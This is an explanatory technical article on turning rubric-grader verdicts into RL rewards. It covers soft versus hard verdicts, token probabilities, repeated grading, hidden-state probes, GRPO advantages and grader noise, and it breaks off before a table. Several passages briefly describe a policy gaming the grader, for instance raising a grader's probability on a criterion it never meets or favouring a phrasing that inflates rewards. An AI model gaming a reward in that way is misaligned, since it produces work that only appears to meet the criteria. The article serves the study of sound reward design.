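# Grader probabilities and repeated grades as inputs to rubric rewards

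## From rubric criteria to a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response, a procedure gives it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's weights makes high-reward responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a known solution or running a set of tests, but no such program exists for a question about how to treat a patient. For prompts like that, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted and written for one prompt. A second language model, the grader, checks the response against the rubric. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts that have no clearly verifiable answer.

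The grader usually gives each criterion a hard verdict of pass (1) or fail (0). A soft verdict is a value between 0 and 1. Developers can get it from the probabilities the grader assigns to its possible answers, by averaging repeated grades, or from a classifier trained to produce it. Soft verdicts make the reward smoother, but it is far from obvious that they make it better.

### A rubric, two responses and a score

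The standard setup comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which released about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts, each with its own rubric. A language model wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and they average 7.5 criteria. One medical prompt describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The worked example below uses four of the seven criteria in that prompt's rubric, with their weights from the dataset, to grade two invented responses.

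| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (milliequivalents) over the first 4 hours | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose only partly corrects the problem | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weight earned, out of 16** | | 12 | 14 |

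The reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is its verdict. Response A gets 12/16 = 0.75 and Response B gets 14/16 = 0.875. The division makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or weights.

Suppose Response B recommends "a first dose of 100 to 200 mEq" and gives no time frame. The grader's pass on the dose criterion is then debatable. Had the grader failed it, Response B would have scored 9/16 = 0.5625 and lost to Response A, so this one borderline verdict decides which response training favours.

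Implementations differ in how they weight criteria and handle mistakes. In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numeric weights with a fixed value for each category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional), which would move the two rewards above only slightly, to 0.77 and 0.90. They phrased common mistakes, which they call pitfalls, as things to avoid, so a response earns 0.9 for avoiding one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, allow negative weights and credit the response when an undesirable property is absent. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit from all the positive criteria.

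A bigger change is to skip the separate verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues had the grader read the whole rubric and return one rating from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation. This version did best in their experiments. Compared with a grader that rated responses without a rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A single rating leaves no verdicts on individual criteria to soften. The nearest equivalent is the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their token probabilities. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) used the expected rating as a training reward.

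The weighted sum does not require verdicts of 0 or 1. Gunjal and colleagues note that their formula extends to continuous scores, though they tested only binary checks. The general formula in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise uses a "criterion-specific score" where a binary verdict would go. Binary grading is still common. For example, *CoCA* (October 2026) adopts it as the protocol of prior work.

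### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the model being trained (the policy) produces a group of responses, called rollouts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and graded them with GPT-4o-mini. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

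Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, a group of four might contain Responses A and B from above and two responses that pass only the formula criterion, which earn 5/16 = 0.3125 each. The mean reward is 0.5625 and the standard deviation is about 0.254, so Response A gets an advantage of 0.74, Response B gets 1.23, and the other two get −0.98 each.

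The update makes a response more likely if it scores better than its group and less likely if it scores worse, regardless of how good the response is on its own. All tokens in a response share the same advantage, so the update strengthens the vague dosing sentence in Response B as much as the clear explanation that raised its score.

When all rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero, so the group provides no training signal. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, set the normalized rewards to zero in this case because they consider such samples too hard or too easy for the current policy.

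Hard verdicts produce ties fairly easily. A rubric with four criteria allows at most 16 patterns of passes and fails, and different patterns can earn the same reward, a weakness that *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tries to fix. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response with the right formula and no dose scores 5/16, the same as one with the right dose and no formula.

### A grader is a distribution over verdicts

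A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step selects one. Suppose the grader, asked whether Response B meets the dose criterion, puts 0.7 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No". Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that most earlier work turned such probabilities into a hard verdict by taking either the most probable token or a random sample. The binary reward of Su and colleagues is a random sample.

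Taking the most probable verdict gives a pass every time. It is repeatable, but it treats 0.7 like 0.99, and a small change in the response's wording that moved the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 would flip the verdict. A random draw gives a pass in seven gradings out of ten and a fail in the other three. The soft verdict is simply 0.7, which contributes 3.5 of the 5 points. For the group of four, the choice plays out like this:

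| Verdict on Response B's dose | B's reward | Advantage of A | Advantage of B | Advantage of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable: pass | 0.875 | 0.74 | 1.23 | −0.98 |
| Random draw: pass (7 times in 10) | 0.875 | 0.74 | 1.23 | −0.98 |
| Random draw: fail (3 times in 10) | 0.563 | 1.44 | 0.42 | −0.93 |
| Soft: 0.7 | 0.781 | 0.93 | 1.07 | −1.00 |

An unlucky draw nearly doubles Response A's advantage, even though Response A and its grading are unchanged. Errors on one rollout change the advantages of the others through the group mean and standard deviation.

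The table also shows why "soft against hard" is an ambiguous comparison, because a hard verdict can be either a random draw or the most probable verdict. Averaged over many random draws, Response B's reward is 0.7 × 0.875 + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.781, exactly the soft value. Replacing random draws with soft verdicts therefore keeps the average reward and removes the sampling noise. The most probable verdict has no sampling noise, and replacing it with a soft verdict changes the reward itself, from 0.875 to 0.781. An experiment that uses random draws as its baseline mostly tests noise reduction, while one that uses the most probable verdict tests whether the grader's probabilities carry useful information that rounding discards.

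Repeated grading can also produce binary verdicts. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) asks the grader about each criterion several times and computes the share of passes, which is a soft verdict, but then compares that share with a threshold and records a 1 or a 0. With a threshold of one half, this is a majority vote, which approaches the most probable verdict as the number of votes grows.

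### Partial credit is something else

*Soft-SVeRL* trains on hard verdicts, despite its title. Its "soft reward" is the fraction of criteria passed, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3. The weighted sum gives this kind of partial credit whether the verdicts are hard or soft. Response A's 0.75, for example, comes entirely from ones and zeros. *V-Rubrics* explicitly combines binary scores for each criterion into "importance-weighted partial credit" for the response.

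Other papers use "soft" and "hard" in both senses. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a project on mathematics and programming, the soft reward is the share of test cases that a program passes, and the hard reward is given only if the program passes all of them. Training with the soft reward led to a score of 61.0 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench V5, compared with 59.2 for the hard reward. Running test cases involves no grader model, so this result is not evidence about soft verdicts. Su and colleagues use "soft" for the probability of the judgment token when a grader decides whether a whole answer matches a reference. This is a soft verdict, although the grader answers one overall question instead of applying a rubric.

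The distinction matters because partial credit changes the training target. Dash and colleagues treat full success on every requirement as the ideal target and credit for incomplete responses as a bias, to be weighed against the benefit of a denser and less noisy signal. Under that strict target, Response A would earn nothing. A soft verdict expresses uncertainty about whether one criterion holds, without deciding how much credit an incomplete response deserves.

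A fractional grade can also represent partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a grading prompt in which the grader scores each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means the answer is partly correct, incomplete or slightly wrong. A grader can put nearly all its probability on that 0.5, whereas a token probability of 0.5 on "Yes" means that pass and fail are equally likely outputs. In practice the two probably overlap somewhat, since a grader forced to answer yes or no about a half-met criterion may well split its probability. But a stated score of 0.5 is a judgment about the response, and the policy can earn it reliably by partly meeting the criterion.

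### Four things to find out

The clearest benefit of soft verdicts is less noise. If the hard verdicts were random draws, replacing them with probabilities removes a calculable amount of variance. The smoothness of soft verdicts can help or hurt. They rarely tie exactly, so groups that used to tie and produce no update now produce one, and GRPO enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 give advantages of −1 and +1, just as 0 and 1 would. This helps if the extra 0.01 reflects quality that hard verdicts missed, but if it reflects only a turn of phrase, the policy learns to favor that phrasing.

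Which of these happens depends partly on calibration, the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. A probability of 0.7 describes how often this grader would answer "Yes" if sampled repeatedly. Resampling the same grader can't show whether 70% of such passes would be correct, so that has to be measured separately. Probabilities may also cluster near 0 and 1, a problem called saturation, which makes the soft verdict nearly the same as a hard one.

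The methods differ in how many grader calls they need. With 16 rollouts and an average of 7.5 criteria, grading each criterion separately takes about 120 calls per prompt, and grading each one five times would take 600. A single call can also return token probabilities, but only if the grader's provider exposes them. Liu and colleagues could not get them for Gemini, so they ran their probability-based reward with other graders.

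Graders also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini, the grader in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. It passed criteria that the panel failed in 10.3% of medical verdicts and 19.8% of science verdicts, and failed criteria that the panel passed in 6.8% and 4.4%. Because the panel also consists of language models, these figures measure disagreement with stronger graders and only approximate true error. *MetaRubric* (2026) also examines how wrongly credited criteria distort the GRPO signal.

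A soft verdict would cut the undeserved credit from a wrong pass almost in half if the grader gave the pass a probability of 0.55, but would barely reduce it at 0.98. It would also give some credit for failures that a hard verdict scores at zero. A criterion that the response plainly misses, graded at 0.1, adds a tenth of its weight to the reward, and a policy can raise that 0.1 to 0.3 without ever meeting the criterion. Whether soft verdicts reduce the damage from grader errors or spread it over more responses depends on which probabilities the grader assigns when it is wrong, and on how the policy shifts them during training.

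## How a soft verdict is computed

In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated machine-written summaries and dialogue. On some tasks one rating, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, was far more common than the others, and the models usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so texts of different quality tied. To address this, *G-EVAL* used the probabilities of all the possible ratings instead of only the rating the model wrote.

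### The expected rating

G-Eval works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a description of the task and defines one quality to rate, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. From this text, the model writes a list of evaluation steps. For coherence, the list tells the grader to identify the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
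3. The grader receives the description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, followed by a form with room for a score only.
4. The developer multiplies each possible rating $s_i$ by its token probability $p(s_i)$ and adds up the results.

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

If the grader puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on the ratings 3, 4 and 5, the expected rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1, while the most probable rating is 4. To use the expected rating as a soft verdict on one criterion, the developer has to map it onto the range from 0 to 1, for example by computing (4.1 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.775.

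G-Eval was designed for evaluation, and its GPT-4 version reached a rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries. When the expected rating is used as a reward, it doesn't show how widely the grader's probabilities are spread. A grader that is certain of a 4 and a grader that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 both produce 4.0. To compare pairs of responses, Wang and colleagues tried a risk-averse version that subtracts a measure of downside spread, the square root of the average squared shortfall below the mean. The certain 4 stays at 4.0, the even split drops to 3.29, and the 4.1 from the example drops to 3.60. In a reward, the same subtraction would favor responses that the grader is unlikely to rate low.

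### Yes or no

Most rubric criteria are pass or fail, so only two verdicts matter. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the grader a question, a response and one criterion. They end the prompt just before the verdict and read the probabilities the grader assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

Software usually reports these as natural logarithms. Suppose the log-probability is −0.36 for "Yes" and −1.39 for "No". Exponentiating gives probabilities of about 0.70 and 0.25, and the missing 0.05 lies on other tokens, such as "The" or "Partially". Renormalizing removes those other tokens:

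$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{0.698}{0.698 + 0.249} \approx 0.74$$

Xie and colleagues apply the logistic function to the difference of the two log-probabilities, which gives the same number:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}) = -0.36 + 1.39 = 1.03$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $P(\text{Yes})$ gives the second, so either can be used. For a binary verdict, Xie and colleagues record a pass if $\Delta$ is above 0, which means $p$ is above one half. They use $p$ itself in the weighted sum when they compute a response's rubric score.

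If the grader is asked whether a response makes some mistake, the reward should use $1 - p$, because a high probability of "Yes" means a worse response. Xie and colleagues, like Gunjal and colleagues, phrase pitfalls as things to avoid, so "Yes" always means that the response complies.

Renormalizing also hides how much probability the grader put on other tokens. Probabilities of 0.02 for "Yes" and 0.01 for "No" become a score of 0.67, even though 97% of the probability was on neither answer. Recording the combined probability of the two verdicts alongside the score is useful because a low total suggests that the prompt or the token position is wrong.

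### Averages and votes over repeated grades

A developer who can't see the token probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question several times. With $J$ sampled verdicts $v_1, \dots, v_J$, the soft verdict is their mean:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} v_j$$

For yes/no verdicts, this is the share of passes. Five samples allow only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so a grader whose underlying probability of giving a pass is 0.74 will usually produce 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

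Rating probabilities can also be estimated by sampling repeatedly. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities in 2023, so Liu, Iter and colleagues sampled 20 ratings for each text and used the frequency of each rating as its probability. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also ran G-Eval 20 times per response, and *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024) took about 100 samples. Siledar and colleagues note that, with sampled frequencies, the G-Eval formula reduces to an ordinary mean. For example, if a grader returns four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s, the estimated probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the weighted sum is 4.1, which is also the mean of the 20 ratings.

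The frequencies match the token probabilities only at temperature 1, which both 20-sample studies used. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. At 0.5, sampling doubles the differences between log-probabilities, and the grader from the example would answer "Yes" about 89% of the time instead of 74%. At 0, it returns the most probable answer almost every time, so averaging adds almost no information.

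A threshold on the share of passes, as in *Soft-SVeRL*, turns the soft verdict back into a hard one and decides how strict it is. For a grader that answers "Yes" with probability 0.74, five independent samples give these results:

| Passes required out of 5 | Chance that the final verdict is a pass |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 5 | 22% |

The plain share of passes would average 0.74 in all three cases. A threshold also discards the margin of the vote, so under the three-vote rule a response that passes 3–2 scores the same as one that passes 5–0.

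### A classifier on the grader's hidden states

Before a language model produces token probabilities, it converts the input, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called hidden states. These can contain information about whether a response meets a criterion, even when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" reflect that information poorly. Xie and colleagues extract this information with a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input.

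They run the grader on the question, the response and one criterion, and take the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the prompt from one chosen layer. They standardize each number in it, using the mean and standard deviation from the training data. The probe then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot h + b)}}$$

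Training adjusts only the weights $a$ and the constant $b$, and the grader stays unchanged. The probe that Xie and colleagues used as a reward needed 3,766 pass/fail labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. The policy trained on the best version of the probe scored higher than one trained on a larger grader's written verdicts.

Unlike a token probability, a probe's output estimates how likely GPT-4o would be to mark the criterion as met, whatever the small grader would have answered, so GPT-4o's consistent mistakes become part of the training target. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, instead trained probes to predict correctness. They had models judge their own answers to mathematics problems and took the labels from the reference solutions.

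Xie and colleagues reweight one of the two classes during training, which helps when passes and fails are unequal in number but can shift the predicted probabilities. Gulati and Wunder also balance the classes, so they call their outputs scores and don't treat them as calibrated probabilities. Because a weighted sum of verdicts depends on their actual values, a shift can change which response earns the higher reward even if it preserves the ranking on each criterion.

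### What written reasoning changes

A token's probability depends on all the preceding text, so if the grader explains its judgment before giving it, the probability of the verdict depends on that explanation.

Response B in the bicarbonate example gives a range of 100 to 200 mEq and no time frame. The grader might write an analysis noting that the range includes the required 150 mEq and conclude that the response passes. The probability of "Yes" after that text could be 0.98. In a second analysis, the grader might reach the same conclusion, with "Yes" at 0.95. In a third, it might object to the missing time frame, leaving "Yes" at 0.04. Each probability is conditional on one chain of reasoning, so no single one shows that the grader's conclusion depends on which chain it writes.

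The grader's overall probability of a pass, when it reasons first, is an average over all the chains $r$ it might write, each weighted by its probability. Sampling $K$ chains gives an estimate:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{Yes} \mid r) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid r_k)$$

For the three chains above, the estimate is (0.98 + 0.95 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.66. Counting each chain's most probable final verdict would give 2/3, almost the same. Once reasoning has pushed each probability close to 0 or 1, nearly all the useful variation is between chains, so reading the final token probability adds little to a simple count.

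In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained graders to check solutions to reasoning problems. The grader wrote out its check and then answered whether the solution was correct. The solution's score was the grader's probability of answering "Yes", averaged over several sampled checks.

Wang and colleagues measured how much a single explanation narrows a grader's rating distribution. They had graders rate responses from 1 to 9, with and without writing a brief explanation first, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known preferred answer, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating distribution was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Because they always used the most probable explanation, these figures exclude the spread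 across different explanations, which could be much larger.

Liu, Iter and colleagues use "chain of thought" to mean G-Eval's evaluation steps, which the model writes from the task description and the definition before the grader sees the particular summary. The form then asks only for a score, so G-Eval's token probabilities depend on a fixed set of instructions, with no written analysis of the individual response. The main prompt of Siledar and colleagues, by contrast, asks for a step-by-step explanation of each summary before the rating, so their mean over about 100 samples averages over explanations as well as ratings.

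Averaging over reasoning chains estimates a different quantity from the probability the grader gives without reasoning. The grader may put 0.6 on "Yes" when it has to answer immediately but pass the same response in 95% of its written analyses, because working through the problem changes its answer. Only a comparison with reliable labels can show which way of grading is more accurate.

The same dependence appears when a grader answers a whole rubric in one reply. Its probability for the fourth criterion, for example, is conditional on the three verdicts it has already written. Xie and colleagues avoid this by grading one criterion per prompt, which requires more calls.

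### Finding the verdict in the output

The formulas assume that the program knows which token holds the verdict. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, show what the raw data look like. They had GPT-4o-mini rate journal articles on the scale of the UK's national research assessment, from 1* to 4*, and requested the five most probable tokens at each position. One reply consisted of five tokens: "Score", a colon, a space, "3", and an asterisk with line breaks. The fourth position carried the rating:

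| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | −0.003 | 0.99678 | kept |
| "2" | −5.753 | 0.00317 | kept |
| "4" | −9.878 | 0.00005 | kept |
| space | −17.378 | below 0.0000001 | dropped |
| " three" | −19.628 | below 0.0000001 | dropped |

Their program scans the reply until it reaches a valid rating, takes all the valid ratings listed at that position, divides each one's probability by their sum, and uses the results as weights to average the ratings. The average here is 2.997. At the first position, the only rating listed was "3", with a probability of about 0.0006. If the program had used that position, renormalizing would have produced a rating of exactly 3 with apparent certainty.

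One verdict can also correspond to several tokens, since "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space are separate entries in most vocabularies. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of every token that expresses each verdict before renormalizing. Matching tokens by their first letters also counts unrelated words. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, 765 tokens matched "No", including " not" and " November". In their tests, replacing this rule with exact matching changed AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, by at most 0.0011. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the values themselves, which a rubric reward adds together, could still have changed.

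Ratings that span more than one token cause a worse error. Some models split "10" into "1" and "0". On a scale from 1 to 10, the probability of "1" at the first position then covers both the lowest and highest ratings, so a grader certain of a 10 looks like one certain of a 1. Wang and colleagues' 1-to-9 scale avoids this. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 100 and reads the probabilities of the number tokens, which works only if the model represents each number as one token.

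The formula in that study also doesn't rescale the probabilities of the score tokens to sum to 1 when other tokens get some of the probability. In the study's example, GPT-4o puts 0.6 on "30" and 0.4 on "40", for a score of 34. If a tenth of the probability had gone to words instead, with the rest divided in the same proportion, the formula as written would give 30.6, and the response would lose points because of the grader's formatting.

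Verdicts in words can also be several tokens long. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) has a grader compare a summary with a reference and answer "Better", "Worse" or "Similar". It sums the log-probabilities of each label's tokens and then applies a softmax, which exponentiates the sums and divides each result by the total of the results. This extends the yes/no renormalization to longer labels. A label whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.72 before the division. The second token's probability must be conditional on the first token, but an ordinary reply comes with alternatives only for the tokens that follow the grader's own wording, so the developer generally has to run the grader on each of the other labels to score them.

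### When the interface returns only part of the distribution

A developer who runs an open model can see the full distribution and the hidden states. Commercial services return less, and their limits change. In April 2025, Thelwall and Yang worked with a maximum of five tokens per position from OpenAI's interface and reported that Gemini returned none. Gulati and Wunder (2026) give 20 as the typical maximum. Published figures may be out of date, so the provider's current documentation is the source to use for a particular grader's limit.

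Seeing only the top 20 tokens seems to matter little for yes/no questions. Gulati and Wunder recalculated their scores under that limit, assigning 0.5 when neither verdict was on the list, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. They used the fallback value for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any setting, and for none in four of the six settings. If one verdict is missing from the list, its probability can't exceed the smallest one shown, so setting it to zero is usually safe. In the research-rating example above, the missing 1* had a probability of at most 0.000000003. The limit could matter more on a 0-to-100 scale, because a list of 20 tokens leaves out at least 81 of the 101 possible ratings. How much it matters depends on how widely the grader spreads its probability.

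If the interface returns no probabilities, repeated sampling still works. Thelwall and Yang found that asking the grader to state its own probabilities performed badly. They asked GPT-4o-mini for the percentage chance of each rating. In medicine and the life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same estimate of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for 1* to 4*. When the model rated those articles directly, it chose 3* more than 90% of the time, compared with the 40% it had estimated. The token probabilities were much closer to the ratings it gave.

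Token probabilities from a commercial service can vary even when the input is the same. Thelwall and Yang submitted the same article five times, and four of the replies were identical. The probabilities of 3* and 4* were 0.82 and 0.18 in two of those four replies, and 0.92 and 0.08 in the other two, so the expected rating was either 3.18 or 3.08. In GRPO, two identical rollouts could therefore receive different rewards.

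## What theory says about noise, ties and bias

Token probabilities and repeated grades both estimate the probability $p$ that the grader passes a given response on a given criterion. A developer can base the reward on a single verdict, which is a pass with probability $p$, on the most probable verdict, or on $p$ itself.

### One draw, the most probable verdict, or the probability

A drawn verdict equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is

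$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p),$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $p$ is one half and falls to about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The last three columns below give the change in the average verdict when a better response raises $p$.

| Input | Average | Variance | $p$: 0.2 → 0.4 | $p$: 0.45 → 0.55 | $p$: 0.6 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Most probable verdict | 0 below one half, 1 above | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
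| The probability | $p$ | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

The rubric reward is a weighted sum, so if sampled verdicts and grader probabilities give the same average score on each criterion, they also give the same average reward for the whole response. If the grader puts 0.6 on "Yes" for a criterion that the response misses, sampled verdicts award the full weight 60% of the time on average, and the soft verdict awards 60% of the weight every time. The policy gets the same undeserved credit on average either way, but the soft verdict gives it with less noise.

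If the reward uses the grader's probability $p$ that a criterion is met, instead of the most probable verdict, every increase in $p$ raises the reward in proportion to its size. Using the most probable verdict rounds $p$ to 0 or 1, so a policy gains nothing by raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.4, gains the criterion's full weight when $p$ crosses one half, and gains nothing from further increases.

Which input lies closer to the truth depends on calibration. Suppose that among the verdicts with $p$ = 0.7, a share $c$ of the criteria are really met. The average squared distance between each input and the correct value of 1 or 0 is then:

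| Input at $p$ = 0.7 | Overconfident, $c$ = 0.5 | Calibrated, $c$ = 0.7 | Underconfident, $c$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Most probable verdict (pass) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| The probability | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For any $p$ above one half, the probability is a better estimate than the rounded verdict when $c$ is below $(1+p)/2$, which is 0.85 here. The rule for $p$ below one half is the mirror image. The probability is therefore better when the grader is calibrated or overconfident, and rounding is better when the grader is usually right but underconfident.

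### Noise after K criteria and J samples

Suppose the grader judges each of $K$ criteria $J$ times and the reward uses the share of passes. For one criterion, the mean of $J$ independent draws has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/J$. Multiplying each criterion by its weight multiplies its variance by the weight squared, and dividing the sum by the total weight divides the variance by the square of that total:

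$$\text{Var}(r) = \frac{\sum_k w_k^2\, p_k(1-p_k)}{J\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}$$

With equal weights and equal probabilities, this reduces to $p(1-p)/(KJ)$. Unequal weights leave more noise because a few heavy criteria dominate the sum. The weights of 5, 5, 4 and 2 in the bicarbonate rubric make it about as noisy as a rubric with 3.7 equally weighted criteria.

Take eight equal criteria, all at $p$ = 0.7. The expected reward is 0.7, and its standard deviation depends on the number of samples:

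| Verdicts per criterion | Grader calls per response | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.072 |
| 25 | 200 | 0.032 |
| $p$ read directly | 8 | 0 |

A slightly better response might have $p = 0.9$ on one criterion and $p = 0.7$ on the other seven. The improvement adds 0.2/8 = 0.025 to the expected reward, less than a sixth of the noise in a single grading. With one draw per criterion, the better response scores higher 43% of the time, ties 22% of the time and scores lower 35% of the time. With 25 draws per criterion, it scores higher in about 71% of comparisons, counting ties as half, and it always scores higher when the reward is computed from $p$ directly.

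Each update averages over many rollouts, so independent grading noise averages out along with the rest of the sampling noise, and removing it mainly reduces the number of rollouts needed for the same precision. Grading noise also shrinks the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. Suppose the expected rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. With one draw per criterion, grading noise adds 0.026 to the variance. It then makes up 54% of the total variance, and a real difference in quality produces an advantage only about two-thirds as large as it would without the noise. With five draws, the noise makes up 19% of the variance and the advantage keeps 90% of its size.

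### If grader errors were coin flips

The calculation so far covers noise around the grader's own average, which may be wrong. Dash and colleagues model the mistakes too. In their item error model, the grader passes a met criterion with probability $t$ (its true positive rate) and an unmet one with probability $f$ (its false positive rate). With $Y_k = 1$ for a met criterion and 0 for an unmet one, the chance of a pass is

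$$\mu_k = f + (t - f)\,Y_k.$$

Their Proposition 1 gives the variance of the average of $K$ hard verdicts, assuming that the verdicts are independent once the prompt and response are fixed:

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k v_k\right) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \le \frac{1}{4K}$$

The bound holds because $\mu(1-\mu)$ is at most one quarter. The grading noise in the policy gradient is this variance multiplied by the squared length of the gradient of the response's log-probability, so it shrinks at the same rate. Using a single pass/fail verdict on the whole response does not reduce the noise in this way.

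To estimate the two rates, Dash and colleagues compared verdicts from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with rule-based labels. The model passed 87.3% of met criteria and 28.3% of unmet ones. For a response that meets five of eight criteria, those rates give an expected score of 0.652 instead of 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.135, below the bound of 0.177. Average scores range from 0.283 for a response that meets no criteria to 0.873 for one that meets them all. The errors therefore narrow the range of average scores, but they don't change the order.

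Under this model, soft verdicts would give GRPO exactly the same advantages as a perfect grader. The grader's probability would be $t = 0.873$ for every met criterion and $f = 0.283$ for every unmet one, so the soft reward would equal $f + (t-f)$ times the true score. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the $f$, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the $(t-f)$. The case for using soft verdicts to protect against grader errors therefore depends on how closely real errors resemble coin flips.

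However, Dash and colleagues state in their Corollary 3 that a longer checklist reduces the variance but does not remove the bias from partial credit. Soft verdicts don't remove it either. For example, a response that meets seven of eight criteria should earn nothing under their strict target. With the rates above, its expected checklist score is 0.80, so its average squared error against that target is at least 0.64. When GPT-OSS-20B judged incomplete responses as a whole, it wrongly passed 33.8% of them, which gives an average squared error of only 0.34.

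### Errors that repeat

Real graders tend to make the same mistake again when they see the same response. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single verdict's error across many responses, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of two verdicts on the same response and criterion. The variance of the average of $J$ errors contains $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

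Extra samples shrink only the second term. However many the developer buys, the variance stays above $\rho\sigma^2$.

Separate grader calls don't share any random numbers, so the correlation comes from what they do share, namely the response, the prompt and the grader's weights. Two invented graders show the effect. Both wrongly pass 20% of unmet criteria when asked once. The first has $p$ = 0.2 on every unmet criterion, so each mistake is bad luck. The second has $p$ = 0.9 on a fifth of them, perhaps those where the response sounds authoritative, and 0.025 on the rest. The table gives the standard deviation of the error:

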